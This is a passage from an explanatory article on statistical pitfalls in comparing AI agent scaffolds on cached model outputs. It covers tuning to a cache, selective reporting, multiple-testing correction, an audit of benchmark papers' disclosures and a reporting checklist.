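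A cache also affects every comparison that uses it. The base scaffold solves 250 tasks on average, but about one cache in 25 would contain at least 270 correct answers. On a cache with exactly 270, a check that rescues 10% of failures and spoils 2% of successes would gain only 3.5 points on average, because it has fewer failures to rescue. Any other check with these rates would also look slightly worse than it is, so testing more such checks on the same cache would not reveal the problem.

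The solution is to generate several caches independently. Each cache then counts as one more draw per task in the formulas above.

### Tuning a scaffold on a cache

A developer who tries many versions of a scaffold on one cache can overfit to the random variation in its outputs. Suppose none of 20 versions of the check has any real effect, but each changes the result on 6% of the 500 tasks at random. If their errors are independent, the best version will beat the base scaffold by about 2 points on average, but its expected gain on a fresh cache will be zero.

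Developers who use live calls also pick versions that won by luck, and their measurements are noisier to begin with. But when they rerun the winner, it gets new outputs and usually loses much of its lead. On a cache, rerunning the winner reproduces its whole lead, and the low cost of each test encourages developers to try more versions.

Developers can also fit a scaffold directly to the stored text. Suppose the cached edit for the leap-year task is faulty because it never mentions the number 400, and the developer adds a rule that rejects any edit without that number. The rule correctly rejects this edit, but it would also reject a correct edit that calls a standard library function to test for leap years.

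Using several caches during development makes this kind of fitting harder, but the final test should still be a live run on fresh outputs, after the developer has finalised the scaffold and the analysis. Both arms can share a new, initially empty cache during this run, so the test keeps the precision of shared outputs. Ideally, the test also uses tasks set aside from the start, since a developer can fit the tasks as well as the outputs. If the developer changes the scaffold after seeing the result, the new version needs another fresh test.

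### Choosing runs, tasks and variants after seeing the results

**Reporting the best run.** With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best of three runs is on average 1.3 points above the true mean, and the best of ten is 2.3 points above it. A new scaffold's best run could therefore beat an equally good scaffold's single run by 2 points.

Researchers can make a similar mistake by comparing one scaffold's pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts solves a task, with another's pass@1, the chance that a single attempt does. This would show a large gap even if the two scaffolds performed equally well. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, Bjarnason and colleagues report 34.4% for pass@1 and 52.9% for pass@5, while all five attempts succeeded on only 15.5% of tasks.

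A researcher who tests two equally good scaffolds after every 100 tasks and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has about a 14% chance of a false positive over 500 tasks. Some tests remain valid under continuous checking, but Kotawala calculates that, for a benchmark of 12,032 questions, one of them would need 2.15 times as many questions to detect the same difference. Fixing the number of tasks and caches in advance requires fewer tasks.

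**Dropping failed runs.** If a scaffold solves 250 of 500 tasks and crashes on 25, leaving out the crashes raises its success rate from 50% to 52.6%. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that two models returned only "no endpoints found" errors because their provider lacked capacity. The final comparison covered the ten models that finished without such failures, which the paper describes as selection bias.

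The rules in Contrast avoid this when the cause is known, because they separate faults of the evaluation system from the agent's own failures. When the cause is unclear, researchers can report the result both ways.

**Testing many variants.** If 20 useless variants each have an independent 5% chance of a significant result, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, and is valid even when the variants share a cache. Kotawala finds that correcting for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number of tasks needed. A split of 25 to 5 would still be significant after that correction, because its p-value of 0.0003 is below the corrected threshold of 0.05/40, or 0.00125.

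*NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark for designing scientific instruments, gives the discordant counts with each exact McNemar test. It also reports running more than a dozen tests and treats only p-values below 0.001 as confirmation.

### What benchmark papers disclose

Published papers often omit the information these analyses need. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that statistical tests were rare. The article *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that 16% used any test. It also criticises unlabelled error bars, which can mislead because a 95% interval extends about twice as far as a standard error. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) notes that some agent benchmarks average three runs but give no interval.

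Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, checked how well papers describe their evaluations. They scored eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older, static benchmarks such as MMLU. They gave each field 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
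|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average per paper | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The audit required papers to report the tokens, money or time used to run the model, and none of the agent papers did. AgentBench gave only the number of model calls. No agent paper identified its software environment by a digest, a code that changes whenever the contents do. Most described the scaffold and its tools well enough for a reader to learn roughly what ran, but not to rebuild it exactly.

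The audit is a pilot in which one person scored each paper once, and some scores were borderline. Leaving out the scaffold field, which static benchmarks do not have, would lower the agent papers' average to 0.36, because they scored better on this field than on average. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest the opposite, that the field pulls the average down. In the text, they give all eight agent papers 0.5 for the benchmark's identity, but in their score sheet they give AgentBench 1.0. The gap in cost reporting is smaller than it looks, because the only paper with full marks reported the cost of training, not of the evaluation. The audit covers papers that introduced benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about more recent comparisons between scaffolds.

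### What to report

A comparison on shared outputs needs details that the audit did not cover, especially about the cache. The right-hand column fills in the list for the 500-task example, assuming the base scaffold makes 19 calls per task and the check adds one.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and arms | Total effect of adding one final check to an otherwise identical scaffold |
| Versions | Dated model name, sampling settings, scaffold versions, environment digest and run dates |
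| Tasks and draws per task | 500 tasks, one draw each |
| Caches | One, generated after tuning ended |
| Hit rate | 95% of the checking scaffold's calls |
| Divergence point | Call 20, the check itself (for arms that diverge at different steps, the median and range) |
| Paired results | Both solve 245, both fail 225, discordant 25 to 5 |
| Difference and interval | +4.0 points, 95% interval 1.9 to 6.1, exact McNemar p = 0.0003 |
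| Full cost | Tokens, time and price for all 20 calls, including the original cost of the 19 cached ones |
| Selection | Number of variants tried, stopping rule, and every excluded run with the reason |
| Data | Results for each task and draw, so that others can repeat the analysis |
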